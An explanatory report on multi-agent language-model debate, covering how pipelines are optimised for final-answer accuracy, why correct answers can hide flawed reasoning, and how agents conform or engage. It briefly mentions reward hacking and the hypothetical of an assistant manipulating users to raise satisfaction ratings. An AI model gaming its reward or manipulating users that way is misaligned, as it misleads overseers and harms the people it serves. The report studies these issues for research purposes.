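# Accuracy-only optimisation of multi-agent AI systems and the quality of reasoning in debate

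## How multi-agent debates work and how they are scored

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. A simple rule then turns the results into a single answer. The method emerged in 2023 as a way to improve reasoning and reduce false statements. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of it, including 14 from 2023 and 70 from roughly the first half of 2025. Most of these studies test debate on mathematics, formal reasoning or general knowledge, where answers are easy to check.

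Designers usually judge a multi-agent team by how many final answers it gets right. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, which a check of the final answer will miss. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models working alone, each with seven or eight billion parameters. It found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. The paper counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, so the exact share depends on that threshold.

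### Agents and pipelines

In this literature, an agent is a language model that has a role and a set of instructions and takes part in an exchange of messages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $A_i(\cdot) = M(\pi_i, \cdot)$, where the model $M$ runs under the role prompt $\pi_i$. The agents in a debate can therefore all be copies of one model, as they are in most published debates. A debating agent doesn't need tools, long-term memory or the ability to act in an environment, which the word "agent" often implies elsewhere.

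A pipeline is the arrangement around the agents: the prompts, the routes that messages take, and the rule that produces the answer. Some designers fix the arrangement by hand and others let a program search for a good one. Li and colleagues describe it with two functions. For a question $x$,

$$m_k = g_k(x, m_{<k}), \qquad y = h(x, m_{1:K}).$$

The function $g_k$ determines which agent writes message $k$ and which earlier messages that agent can read. The function $h$ turns the whole transcript into the final answer $y$.

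Multi-agent debate is one family of pipelines, but Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of it: some researchers expect the agents to converge on a common answer, some do not, and some put a judge in charge. This report focuses on the core procedure, in which agents answer separately, read one another's responses and revise their own in rounds, after which a rule combines their answers.

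### The standard procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the usual reference point for the debate procedure.

1. Each agent receives the question and writes a solution with its working, without access to the others' solutions.
2. A program pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's next prompt.
3. That prompt asks for a new answer, "using the solutions from other agents as additional information". Sharing and revision then repeat for as many rounds as the designer chose.
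4. The most common answer among the last responses becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues put more weight on convergence than on the final vote, since their agents almost always ended on one shared answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, who follow the same procedure, make the vote explicit and write the revision step as

$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P_{\text{debate}}(q,\, o_i^t,\, g_i^{t-1})\big).$$

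In round $t$, agent $i$ uses model $l_i$ to produce a response from the question $q$, the other agents' previous responses $o_i^t$ and its own previous response.

Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, with a version of GPT-3.5 that newer models now far outperform. On sums involving six numbers, a single agent got 67% right, a vote among separate answers got 69%, and debate got 82%. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The gain on sums is well outside the margin of error, but the four-point gap between voting and debate on word problems is not, because the test used only a hundred problems and each figure has an error of almost four points.

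The procedure does not require an agent to examine any particular claim by a particular peer. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Answer Sharing* that this makes it closer to answer sharing than to deliberation, and they add a step in which every agent writes advice to each of the others before any agent revises its answer. The wording of the prompt also matters. Du and colleagues found their agents somewhat "agreeable", and got longer debates and better final answers from prompts that made them more stubborn. The debate prompt in *HCP-MAD* (2026) goes further and lets an agent change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its own reasoning.

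Such variations remain unusual. Of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 72.2% connect every agent to every other and 86.1% pass messages on verbatim. Of the 97 designs with a formal rule for deciding the result, 46.4% use majority voting, the most common method. The reviewers attribute this uniformity to convention, since few studies have compared the alternatives.

### One question, two endings

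In an invented example, a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 2 pencils to each of 24 pupils. How many pencils are left?

In round 1, agent A multiplies 5 by 12 to get 60 pencils, multiplies 24 by 2 to get 48, and subtracts 48 from 60 to get 12. Agent B writes that a box holds 12 pencils, so 12 are left. Agent C also gets 60 but subtracts 24, one pencil per pupil, and answers 36.

In round 2, each agent receives the other two agents' responses. A and B repeat their earlier responses, and the debate can now end in two ways.

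Suppose first that C goes through A's working and sees that A took away two pencils per pupil while C took away one. C checks the question, finds that each pupil does get two, and corrects its answer to 60 − 48 = 12 because of A's reasoning.

Now suppose instead that C writes only that both other agents have 12, and changes 36 to 12. C has copied.

Either way, the last responses are 12, 12 and 12, the vote returns 12, and the debate gets full marks. A vote straight after round 1 would also have got full marks. Four terms describe what this score does not measure.

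**Sound reasoning** is reasoning whose steps are true or justified and support the conclusion, whether or not anyone marks the final answer right. A's reasoning is sound, but B's is not, because the size of a box has no bearing on how many pencils remain. If the teacher had bought 6 boxes, B's rule would still give 12, but the correct answer would be 24. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies the same idea in a checking prompt, which lists guessing, skipped steps, logical errors, arithmetic errors and misused formulas as flaws and tells the checker to record them even when the final answer is correct. A faultless solution is also still sound if a misprint in the answer key causes it to be marked wrong.

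**Engagement** means addressing the content of another agent's argument and changing or keeping one's view because of it. C engages when it uses A's working to correct itself. It would also have engaged if it had found a mistake in A's working and rightly kept its own view. Bao and colleagues list support, rebuttal, refinement and questions as forms of engagement. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) contrasts engagement with ignoring what peers wrote or just repeating one's own claim.

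An agent can write critical-sounding text without engaging with its peer's reasoning, as two transcripts from Du and colleagues show. In one, two agents count hotel laundry. The first correctly finds 15 pieces per room, while the second misreads the question and finds 9. The first agent then wrongly says that its peer had the right number per room and made a mistake only in the final multiplication. The second agent recounts, gets 15, and the debate ends on the correct total. In the other transcript, an agent starts with the correct size of a concert audience, 40. It then writes that its peer's answer of 38.4 is incorrect, but calculates 38.4 itself in the next lines.

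**Conformity** is changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because of their reasons. C conforms when it copies. This can be reasonable, since psychologists have long held that a group's answer counts as evidence, and counts for more the less certain a person is. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a matching pattern in language models, which conform most on the tasks they find hardest. But a group's answer is weaker evidence when the reasoning behind it is poor, and one of the two answers C copied was B's non sequitur. Conformity is easy to overcount, because a model may change its answer merely because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the word only to agents that keep their answer when they reconsider alone but switch to a peer's answer when they see what the others chose.

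Whether agents argue or copy starts to affect the score when the majority is wrong. Suppose B had made C's mistake, so that the answers after round 1 were 12, 36 and 36. If the agents compare their working, B and C can find their error and change to 12, but if they copy the majority, A changes to 36 and no agent has the correct answer. Wynn and colleagues observed losses of this kind, in which agents gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning.

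**Domination** means that one agent decides the outcome while the others add little. A single debate can't establish it, because one agent has to reach the right answer first, but a pattern can appear over many questions. *When Order Matters* (2026) examines debates between a stronger and a weaker agent. It keeps only the questions on which their standalone answers differ and the debate adopts one of the two, then counts how often each agent's answer prevails. If the stronger agent's answer nearly always prevails, the debate yields little more than asking that agent alone. The count doesn't show whether the winning agent persuaded its partner or the partner deferred, which is a reason to read the transcripts.

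### How researchers score a debate

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer matches the reference answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\,[\,y(q) = a^{*}(q)\,],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some studies, Bao and colleagues' among them, also report the average accuracy of the individual agents. An accuracy-only objective is a score for a pipeline that depends on nothing but these matches. The messages $m_1, \dots, m_K$ do not appear in the formula, so both endings of the pencil problem get the same score. A process criterion, by contrast, is a score or rule that depends on how the agents reached the answer.

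Debates are usually compared with a majority vote taken without any discussion. The idea goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which sampled several lines of reasoning from a single model and kept the most common answer. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Voting can help even a model that is usually wrong. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model is right only 30% of the time, but the vote still recovers the correct answer if the wrong answers are scattered. Voting fails when the wrong answers agree, and copies of one model can easily share a mistake. Since the standard debate also ends in a vote, a gain over a single agent does not show that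 the discussion helped. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes much of debate's apparent benefit to the vote on the agents' first answers.

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores other models' text against written criteria. Keramati and colleagues use one to rate each agent's reasoning on instruction following, quality of justification and grounding in evidence. LLM judges cost less than human readers but have known faults. They tend to give longer text higher scores, their results change with the order of the candidates, and they sometimes score the same text differently when asked again.

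Accuracy can also serve as a training signal. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a higher numerical reward. In reasoning tasks, that reward mostly depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on the steps towards it, a limitation noted in *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025). In debate research, *Meta-Moderator* (2026) likewise trains a moderator to maximise accuracy on the task. Any reward creates a risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers did not want.

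### Debate as a contest before a judge

"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it for tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent is trained to win this zero-sum game.

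The three researchers illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration but can assess this one line of argument. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others. Later theoretical work has concentrated on how much computation an honest debater needs. In the original framework, an honest debater might need an exponential number of computing steps to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which a polynomial number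 is enough.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for answer generation. Purpose is a better basis for classifying debates than the tone of the exchange. For example, Li and colleagues test an "adversarial debate" in which one agent proposes a solution, another opposes it and a third decides, but the aim is still to answer benchmark questions.

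In the oversight game of Irving and colleagues, an agent that abandons its line of argument concedes defeat, so the first agent should have lost if it had switched from Alaska to Hawaii. Cooperative debate, by contrast, is supposed to help by getting agents to revise their answers. Oversight debate is meant for questions where the judge has no answer key, and agents are trained on the judge's verdict. Cooperative debate mostly uses benchmarks that have an answer key, which is why accuracy became its default objective.

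## What an accuracy-only objective rewards

With an answer key to hand, designers can leave the choice of pipeline to a program, which tries many arrangements of agents and keeps those that score well. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of pipelines the program can build, and let $y_W(q)$ be the final answer that pipeline $W$ gives to question $q$. The accuracy-only objective is then

$$W^{*} = \arg\max_{W \in \mathcal{W}} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[\,y_W(q) = a^{*}(q)\,]\,\big].$$

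In words, the program searches for the pipeline with the highest expected rate of correct final answers on questions from $\mathcal{D}$. *JudgeFlow* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same formula, but replaces the exact match with a general scoring function, which allows partial credit.

A program cannot try every question of a given kind, so it averages over a set of tuning questions, often a small one. *Agent-UCT* (2026), for example, scores each candidate by its mean F1 on a fixed panel of 150 questions. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. For a right-or-wrong score of about 80%, the standard error on 150 questions is a little over three percentage points. Testing two candidates on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but a change to the agents' discussion that adds one or two points can still easily go unnoticed.

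This kind of target is normal in the field. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of pipeline search, describes the problem as a balance between task quality and running cost. It lists "task score" as the feedback for several search programs, including AFlow and ADAS, which later papers often use for comparison. One exception is VFlow, which relies on a verifier with several levels of checks. Even a wider target can leave out reasoning. *MoFlow* (2026) optimises accuracy, cost, latency, robustness and consistency together, but it calculates both robustness and consistency from how much accuracy varies between runs.

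### How an optimiser searches

An optimiser of this sort proposes a pipeline, runs it on tuning questions, scores the answers, and keeps or alters the pipeline. Published systems differ considerably in the information the optimiser receives before it proposes the next change.

*DebFlow* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses debate to generate proposals for changing a pipeline of agents. The debaters are separate from the agents that answer the questions. Two sides read logs of the current pipeline's errors and argue over how to change its structure and prompts, and a judge either picks a proposal or calls another round of debate. The program then runs the chosen pipeline and records its score and failures. A "reflection" model reads the failed cases and writes advice for the next round of proposals. The score is the share of problems solved in mathematics, F1 in question answering, and the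 share of tasks where the first attempt passes the tests in programming. A run that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning raises the score like any other success, and the reflection model doesn't correct the reasoning because it reads only the failed cases.

In one of their case studies, more than four-fifths of the accuracy gain came with a change to formatting. The starting pipeline scored 47.89% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The optimiser added a review step (48.46%), then a component that writes and runs Python code (48.54%), then a step that generates several solutions and picks the best (49.22%). Together, these three changes to how the agents work added 1.3 points, or about eight problems in the study's full set of 617. The optimiser then added custom formatting to match the expected answer format more closely, and the score rose to 55.46%. This was a sensible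 addition, since an answer that the scoring program can't read counts as wrong, and the prompt had told the debaters that formatting was very important. But the score alone doesn't show whether a gain came from better formatting or better mathematics.

In *FlowReasoner*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a separate pipeline for each request instead of one for a whole benchmark. They train a language model to design the pipelines and restrict it to programming tasks, where test cases can provide feedback. The model writes a pipeline as code, runs it, receives the share of tests the result passes, and revises the pipeline, for ten rounds in their experiments. They define the goal of the search by comparing the final result with the reference answer. During reinforcement learning, the model's reward also includes measures of code complexity and of how much its pipelines differ, so the training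 signal isn't strictly accuracy-only.

Gao and colleagues also use the term "process reward", which could mislead. The "process" is the series of redesign rounds, and the designer gets a score after each one. No part of the reward depends on whether the agents inside the pipeline reason soundly or respond to one another.

*OptiMAS* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its optimiser much more information. At each step, the current team works through a batch of training tasks, and the optimiser receives the team's accuracy and a complete record of every run, including the agents' thoughts, tool calls and working files. The team also works through a separate set of validation tasks, but the optimiser receives only the team's accuracy on these, so that it can't tailor the team to them.

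The optimiser then writes a hypothesis that states what went wrong, which change should fix it, and what later runs should look like if the change works. It makes the change and checks the hypothesis against new records. It keeps the change if the evidence is good and reverses it if the change did harm. Under the system's rules, a rise in accuracy cannot confirm a hypothesis without support from the records.

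OptiMAS therefore shows that an accuracy-driven optimiser can have access to the process. A model that reads whole runs could notice a right answer with a bad argument behind it and propose a remedy. But little in the design encourages this. The sampling procedure returns more often to tasks that the team failed and less often to tasks it solved, and both numbers that the optimiser receives measure final results. The single validation number also matters a lot. When Cheng and colleagues withheld it, the finished team's success rate on software repairs fell from 41.7% to 28.9% with one underlying model and from 68.9% to 64.4% with another, though the test drew on only 100 tasks.

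### Finding the weak block of a pipeline

A pipeline's score doesn't show which part the optimiser should fix. Ma and colleagues' JudgeFlow addresses this by dividing a pipeline into blocks. A block can run a sequence of operations, repeat operations in a loop, or choose between two branches.

1. The pipeline answers each tuning question, and the program scores the final answer.
2. If the answer is right, the program moves on to the next question.
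3. If the answer is wrong, an LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the output of every block. It ranks the blocks by responsibility for the failure, with rank 1 for the most to blame.
4. The program adds up each block's ranks over all failures. The block with the lowest total is the weak one.
5. An optimiser modifies the weak block, removes it or adds another next to it, with a few of the failed runs as examples.
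6. The program scores the new pipeline and keeps the three best candidates found so far as starting points for later rounds.

Suppose a pipeline drafts a solution, tests it and refines it, and fails on three questions. For each failure, the judge ranks the blocks from most to least to blame, with 1 as the most. The ranks for draft, test and refine are 1, 2, 3 for the first failure, 2, 1, 3 for the second and 1, 3, 2 for the third. The totals are 4, 6 and 8, so the optimiser works on the drafting block, which has the lowest. Adding up the ranks makes the result less sensitive to one bad verdict. In a real run on grade-school mathematics, the judge blamed different blocks for different failures, but the block that produced the initial solutions had the lowest total, so the optimiser inserted a refinement step after it.

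The judge supplies information about the process, and it seems to help. On a set of short programming problems, JudgeFlow reached 83.8% with the judge and 80.6% without it. But the final answer still controls the search, because the judge examines only runs that end in a wrong answer, and JudgeFlow uses the score on final answers to decide which pipelines to keep. In the pencil problem from the previous section, agent B confused the size of a box with the number of pencils left but still got the right answer, 12, so JudgeFlow would never send that run to the judge.

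The main obstacle to inspecting successful runs is deciding what to do with the verdicts, because this objective gives no credit for a repair that improves the reasoning behind an already correct answer. Cost is a smaller problem. In one round on grade-school problems, Ma and colleagues spent $0.45 on running the pipeline and $0.01 on the judge. If about nine answers in ten were right, judging every run rather than only the failures would have cost roughly $0.10.

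### From equal scores to less discussion

The concern about accuracy-only optimisation rests on a short argument.

1. Different processes can produce the same accuracy. Agents may correct one another's working, or they may copy, and end with the same answers.
2. The objective gives no reason to prefer one of these processes to the other. Chance, or the order in which the optimiser tried them, settles the matter.
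3. If the objective also charges for length or cost, it favours the cheaper pipeline, which is usually the one with less discussion.
4. Sound exchange therefore survives reliably only where it raises accuracy on the tuning questions, and, once cost counts, only where it raises accuracy by enough to cover its price.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the formula, but they concern only how an optimiser chooses between pipelines, not which pipelines it proposes. Language models design the pipelines in these systems, and they often suggest reviewing and revising even when the score gives them no reason to. The first change in the DebFlow case study was a review step. Discussion added this way can remain in a pipeline, since a tie in score is no reason to remove it either.

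A charge for cost turns the tie into a preference. If the optimiser maximises accuracy minus $\lambda$ times cost, an added exchange between agents survives only if

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} > \lambda\,\Delta\,\text{cost}.$$

Sagar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Harness Search*, provide figures for this trade. Their reward credits success and subtracts penalties for tokens (the units of text a model processes), delay, and additional tools and agents. They compared pipelines that had four or more agents with pipelines that had only one:

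| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens used | Change in success minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0 | 19 times as many | −0.09 |
| MBPP (short programs) | +5 | 3 times | −0.02 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | +9 | 13 times | −0.03 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet editing) | +28 | 14 times | +0.13 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | +34 | 10 times | +0.17 |
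| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | +50 | 22 times | +0.27 |

In the HotpotQA row, the larger teams were nine points more accurate, but the single agent still earned a higher reward. On document questions, the accuracy gain from extra agents easily outweighed their cost, so penalising cost does not always favour a smaller team. The comparison is limited as evidence about debate because most of these agents divide the work as planners, solvers and critics, and do not argue about a shared answer. The larger pipelines may also differ from the smaller ones in other ways, such as the tools they include.

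Debate itself often improves accuracy very little. Ma and colleagues report an average of 74.3% over four mathematics and programming benchmarks both for a standard debate and for a single direct prompt, with the same small model. Compared with the single prompt, debate scored 1.7 points higher on grade-school problems, the same on MATH and 3.6 points lower on short programs. On the three programming benchmarks of Gao and colleagues, debate scored 68.7% and one model alone scored 68.6%. With a stronger model, the scores were 71.3% and 71.4%. Any penalty for the extra computation would lead an optimiser to drop these debates.

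Dropping discussion would be reasonable for those debates, in which nothing required an agent to examine a peer's argument. But they don't show how useful a better form of exchange would be. An optimiser that has dropped discussion because the ordinary kind doesn't improve accuracy has little incentive to search for a kind that might.

How much this matters depends on how often flawed reasoning still gives right answers, and how often a method that works on the tuning questions fails on later ones. If flawed arguments nearly always led to wrong answers, an accuracy score would reward sound reasoning without measuring it, and step 4 would be harmless.

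### Two teams with the same score

An invented example shows how a tie on the tuning questions can hide a difference that matters later. In team A, three agents answer separately and vote. Each is right 71% of the time, and their errors are independent. By the same calculation as for the three voters in the previous section, the majority is right about 80% of the time ($0.71^3 + 3 \times 0.71^2 \times 0.29 \approx 0.796$).

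In team B, agent 1 is right 80% of the time, and agents 2 and 3 copy it. The vote is always unanimous, and it is also right 80% of the time. An accuracy-only objective scores the two teams equally. If the objective also includes running costs, an optimiser can remove team B's two copyists without losing accuracy, and the remaining single agent then scores higher than team A.

Now both teams answer new questions on which agent 1 is right only half the time, while the others do not change. In team B, agents 2 and 3 keep copying agent 1, so the team falls to 50%. Team A is right if agents 2 and 3 are both right, which has probability $0.71^2 \approx 0.504$. It is also right if exactly one of them is right and agent 1 is right too, which adds $2 \times 0.71 \times 0.29 \times 0.5 \approx 0.206$. Team A therefore scores 71%.

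| | Tuning questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Team A (independent agents, vote) | 80% | 71% |
| Team B (all copy agent 1) | 80% | 50% |

The tuning score did not show that team B depended completely on one agent. Whether that dependence does harm is partly luck. If agent 2 had got worse instead, team A would still have fallen to 71%, while team B would have stayed at 80%. If each of the three agents is equally likely to fail, team A averages 71% and team B 70%, but team B's result is far less predictable. A designer who cares about the worst case should want to know that before using team B.

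The example does not support the idea that exchanging reasons helps. Team A's agents never read one another's work, and they are protected because they make different mistakes. Discussion could remove that protection if it led them to share an error. Showing that exchange helps would require another team whose agents read and correct one another's working, and which beats team A's silent vote on the new questions.

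### The precedent in single models

Researchers measured the gap between right answers and sound reasoning in single models before automated pipeline search became common. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. To give feedback on steps, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions by human writers. To give feedback on answers, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. The answer-based version received no human-written steps except five worked examples in the prompt.

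The two versions had similar error rates in their final answers, 23.5% with feedback on answers and 22.3% with feedback on steps. Human raters read 200 solutions from each version, all with correct final answers, and looked for incorrect steps. They found at least one in 19.8% of solutions after answer-based training and in 11.4% after step-based training. The raters often disagreed, so these averages are rough, but the answer-based version did worse whether an error counted only when both raters marked it (7.9% against 4.8%) or when at least one did (31.7% against 18.0%).

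One of the model's solutions is to a problem about Tyrion, who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculates six masks a day. It then says that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a day contains two days, multiplies six by two, and gets the correct answer of 12. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, but it shows what their measure counts. Training on final answers does nothing to discourage nonsensical sentences like these when the arithmetic is right.

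They also found a way of training on answers that reduced reasoning errors. They trained a second model, a reward model, to predict after each step whether a solution would end in the right answer, using labels based only on final answers. They then trained the problem-solving model to produce solutions that the reward model rated highly, instead of keeping every solution with a correct answer. The share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the reward model also choosing among the finished solutions in both cases. The reward model appears to have learned to check steps, because its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with its own answer-based labels only 77% of the time.

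So a target that depends only on answers can still lead to mostly sound steps, at least in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues warn against expecting the same elsewhere, since in mathematics an incorrect step seldom leads to the right answer. In other work, for example, an assistant might raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* gives this warning some support. By its measure, flawed reasoning lay behind 55% of right answers to grade-school mathematics problems and 68% on HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts. But the rate was lowest, at 51%, for multiple-choice science questions.

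Later models still show the gap on much harder problems. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

The count uses a strict definition of error that includes any false claim, even one the model makes while exploring an approach it later abandons. It also depends on difficult judgements. Physicists and language models reviewed the solutions separately and agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24. The 16% is therefore not directly comparable with the 19.8% from 2022 or with the much higher rates in small models. All 24 cases matter to someone who needs every line to be true,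 such as a student learning from the solution. Some may not matter to a reader who needs only a valid route to the answer, since a false claim in an abandoned approach need not weaken the argument that replaces it.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) makes a similar distinction between minor and fatal defects. A panel of language models examined nemotron-3-super's solutions to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, 80% of which had the correct answer. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal, while solutions with right answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal. Keeping only the solutions with right answers would remove about three-quarters of the fatal defects, but roughly one would remain for every six solutions kept.

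## How agents change their answers during debate

An off-the-shelf language model has usually had no training in debate, so researchers have to test how it responds to a peer's answer. It may weigh the peer's argument, or it may only count how many agents chose each answer. *Debate or Vote* shows mathematically that if identical agents only count, debate does not, on average, change an agent's chance of being right.

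### What happens if agents only count

In the mathematical model, every agent keeps a tally for each possible answer. An answer's share of the total is both the agent's belief in it and the probability that the agent will give it. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching tally for every answer it reads, including its own.

Suppose each agent starts with five counts, three of them for the right answer, so that its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads $N$ new answers. Because the agents are identical, each answer is right with probability 0.6, so on average $0.6N$ of them are right. The agent's expected belief is therefore

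$$\frac{3 + 0.6N}{5 + N} = \frac{0.6\,(5 + N)}{5 + N} = 0.6.$$

A single debate can still raise or lower belief in the correct answer. With five agents, belief rises to 0.8 if all five answers are right and falls to 0.4 if only one is. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it stays at 0.6. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

The result applies to the average agent, but the group's vote can become less accurate. On a question with two possible answers, a vote among five independent agents, each with a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer, is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of counting, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. This happens because all the agents have updated on the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads them all.

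The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents that read only their neighbours in a line or a ring may not, because their tallies soon differ. If the agents differ from the start, their beliefs can move towards one another, but the team's average belief doesn't change as long as all the agents read one another and their tallies are the same size.

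A more important assumption is that every answer adds exactly one count, whether it is a guess or comes with a careful proof. Arguments may still be useful, because the result shows only that identical agents gain nothing from debate, on average, unless they give right answers more weight than wrong ones. If the five agents in the example recognised good arguments well enough to count each right answer twice, their average belief would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 in one round.

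Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, similarly conclude that belief drifts towards the right answer if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right. They trained their models to express and use confidence in this way. They also picked varied first answers from a larger pool, which makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer.

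### How well real debates fit the counting model

*Debate or Vote* also compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using teams of five copies of one small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the first answers 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Both models date from 2024. In a smaller test with GPT-4 on four benchmarks, debate always scored within about 1.5 points of the vote.

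The counting model predicts that the average agent's accuracy stays the same from round to round. This was roughly true on most of the benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. Round 1 also seems to come after the first exchange of answers, because Qwen scores 54.0% on arithmetic in that round but 81.4% when it works alone. If so, reading peers' answers lowered Qwen's arithmetic accuracy much more than the counting model predicts.

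Some of the gains in earlier debate studies may come from how programs extracted the agents' answers. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate seemed to beat voting on grade-school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When the agents had to write their final answers in a standard format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%.

Another test used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer once they had given it. After five rounds, debate averaged 82.9% with this rule and 70.8% without it. No real system could apply the rule, and it slightly inflates debate's score, since every extra round gives a wrong agent another chance to reach the right answer. But the size of the gap suggests that agents in ordinary debates abandon many right answers.

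### Large gains on logic puzzles

Debate can do far better on some tasks. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* tested teams on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Each player makes a statement, and the agents have to work out everyone's role. In one four-player puzzle with a single spy, Rachel says she and Violet have the same role, Violet says Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says exactly one of those two is telling the truth. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are knights, so Olivia's statement is false and she is a knave. The fourth player, Peter, is the spy.

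The standard team combined a strong, a middling and a weak performer on these puzzles (GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each debate had three stages.

1. Each agent proposed a role for every player.
2. The agents went through the players one at a time. They argued about each player's role, and then each agent could revise its own answer for that player.
3. A majority vote settled each role, and GPT-5 broke any ties.

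An answer counted as right only if every role was right.

| Players in puzzle | Team's vote before debate | Team's vote after debate | Average agent before debate | Average agent after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.33% | 69.33% | 35.33% | 77.11% |
| 6 | 6.00% | 46.67% | 27.11% | 55.56% |
| 8 | 3.33% | 36.00% | 22.66% | 44.89% |

The gains look larger because a puzzle counts as correct only when all four roles are right. If errors on the four roles were independent, a rise from 77% to 94% accuracy per role would lift the score for the whole puzzle from 35% to 78%. Even so, the average agent clearly improved, which shouldn't happen if agents only count votes.

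In the counting model, a mixed team's average belief also stays where it started, so using different models doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Something must have given correct answers extra weight. The agents may have checked one another's deductions, which is easier in a logic puzzle than in a question about common sense. Or the strongest agent may have been harder to persuade than its teammates, who gradually adopted its view. In the counting model, such an agent has a long tally that a few new answers barely change, and the team's average moves towards its view.

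There is some evidence that the agents used reasons. DeepSeek-R1, acting as an LLM judge, rated the soundness of arguments from 1 to 4. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while agents that behaved irrationally by this standard mostly ended up right less than 55% of the time. Part of this difference may come from how the judge works, since a judge that can solve the puzzle may rate an argument highly because its conclusion is right.

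Some evidence also suggests that the strongest agent mattered a lot. Before debate, the four-player vote was right only half as often as the average agent, as one would expect if two weaker agents often outvoted a stronger one. The researchers conclude that the strongest member limits how well a team can do. The before-and-after figures don't include that member working alone, so they don't show whether the team did any better. The experiment also didn't include agents that went through the players again without reading their peers' responses, so some of the gain may come from the extra thinking.

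Agents that started out sharing a majority's wrong answer usually failed to correct it. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of these cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. More rounds, a different order of discussion and visible confidence scores had no clear effect on accuracy. Other things being equal, debates that began without a majority ended with better answers, which fits the finding of Zhu and colleagues that varied first answers help.

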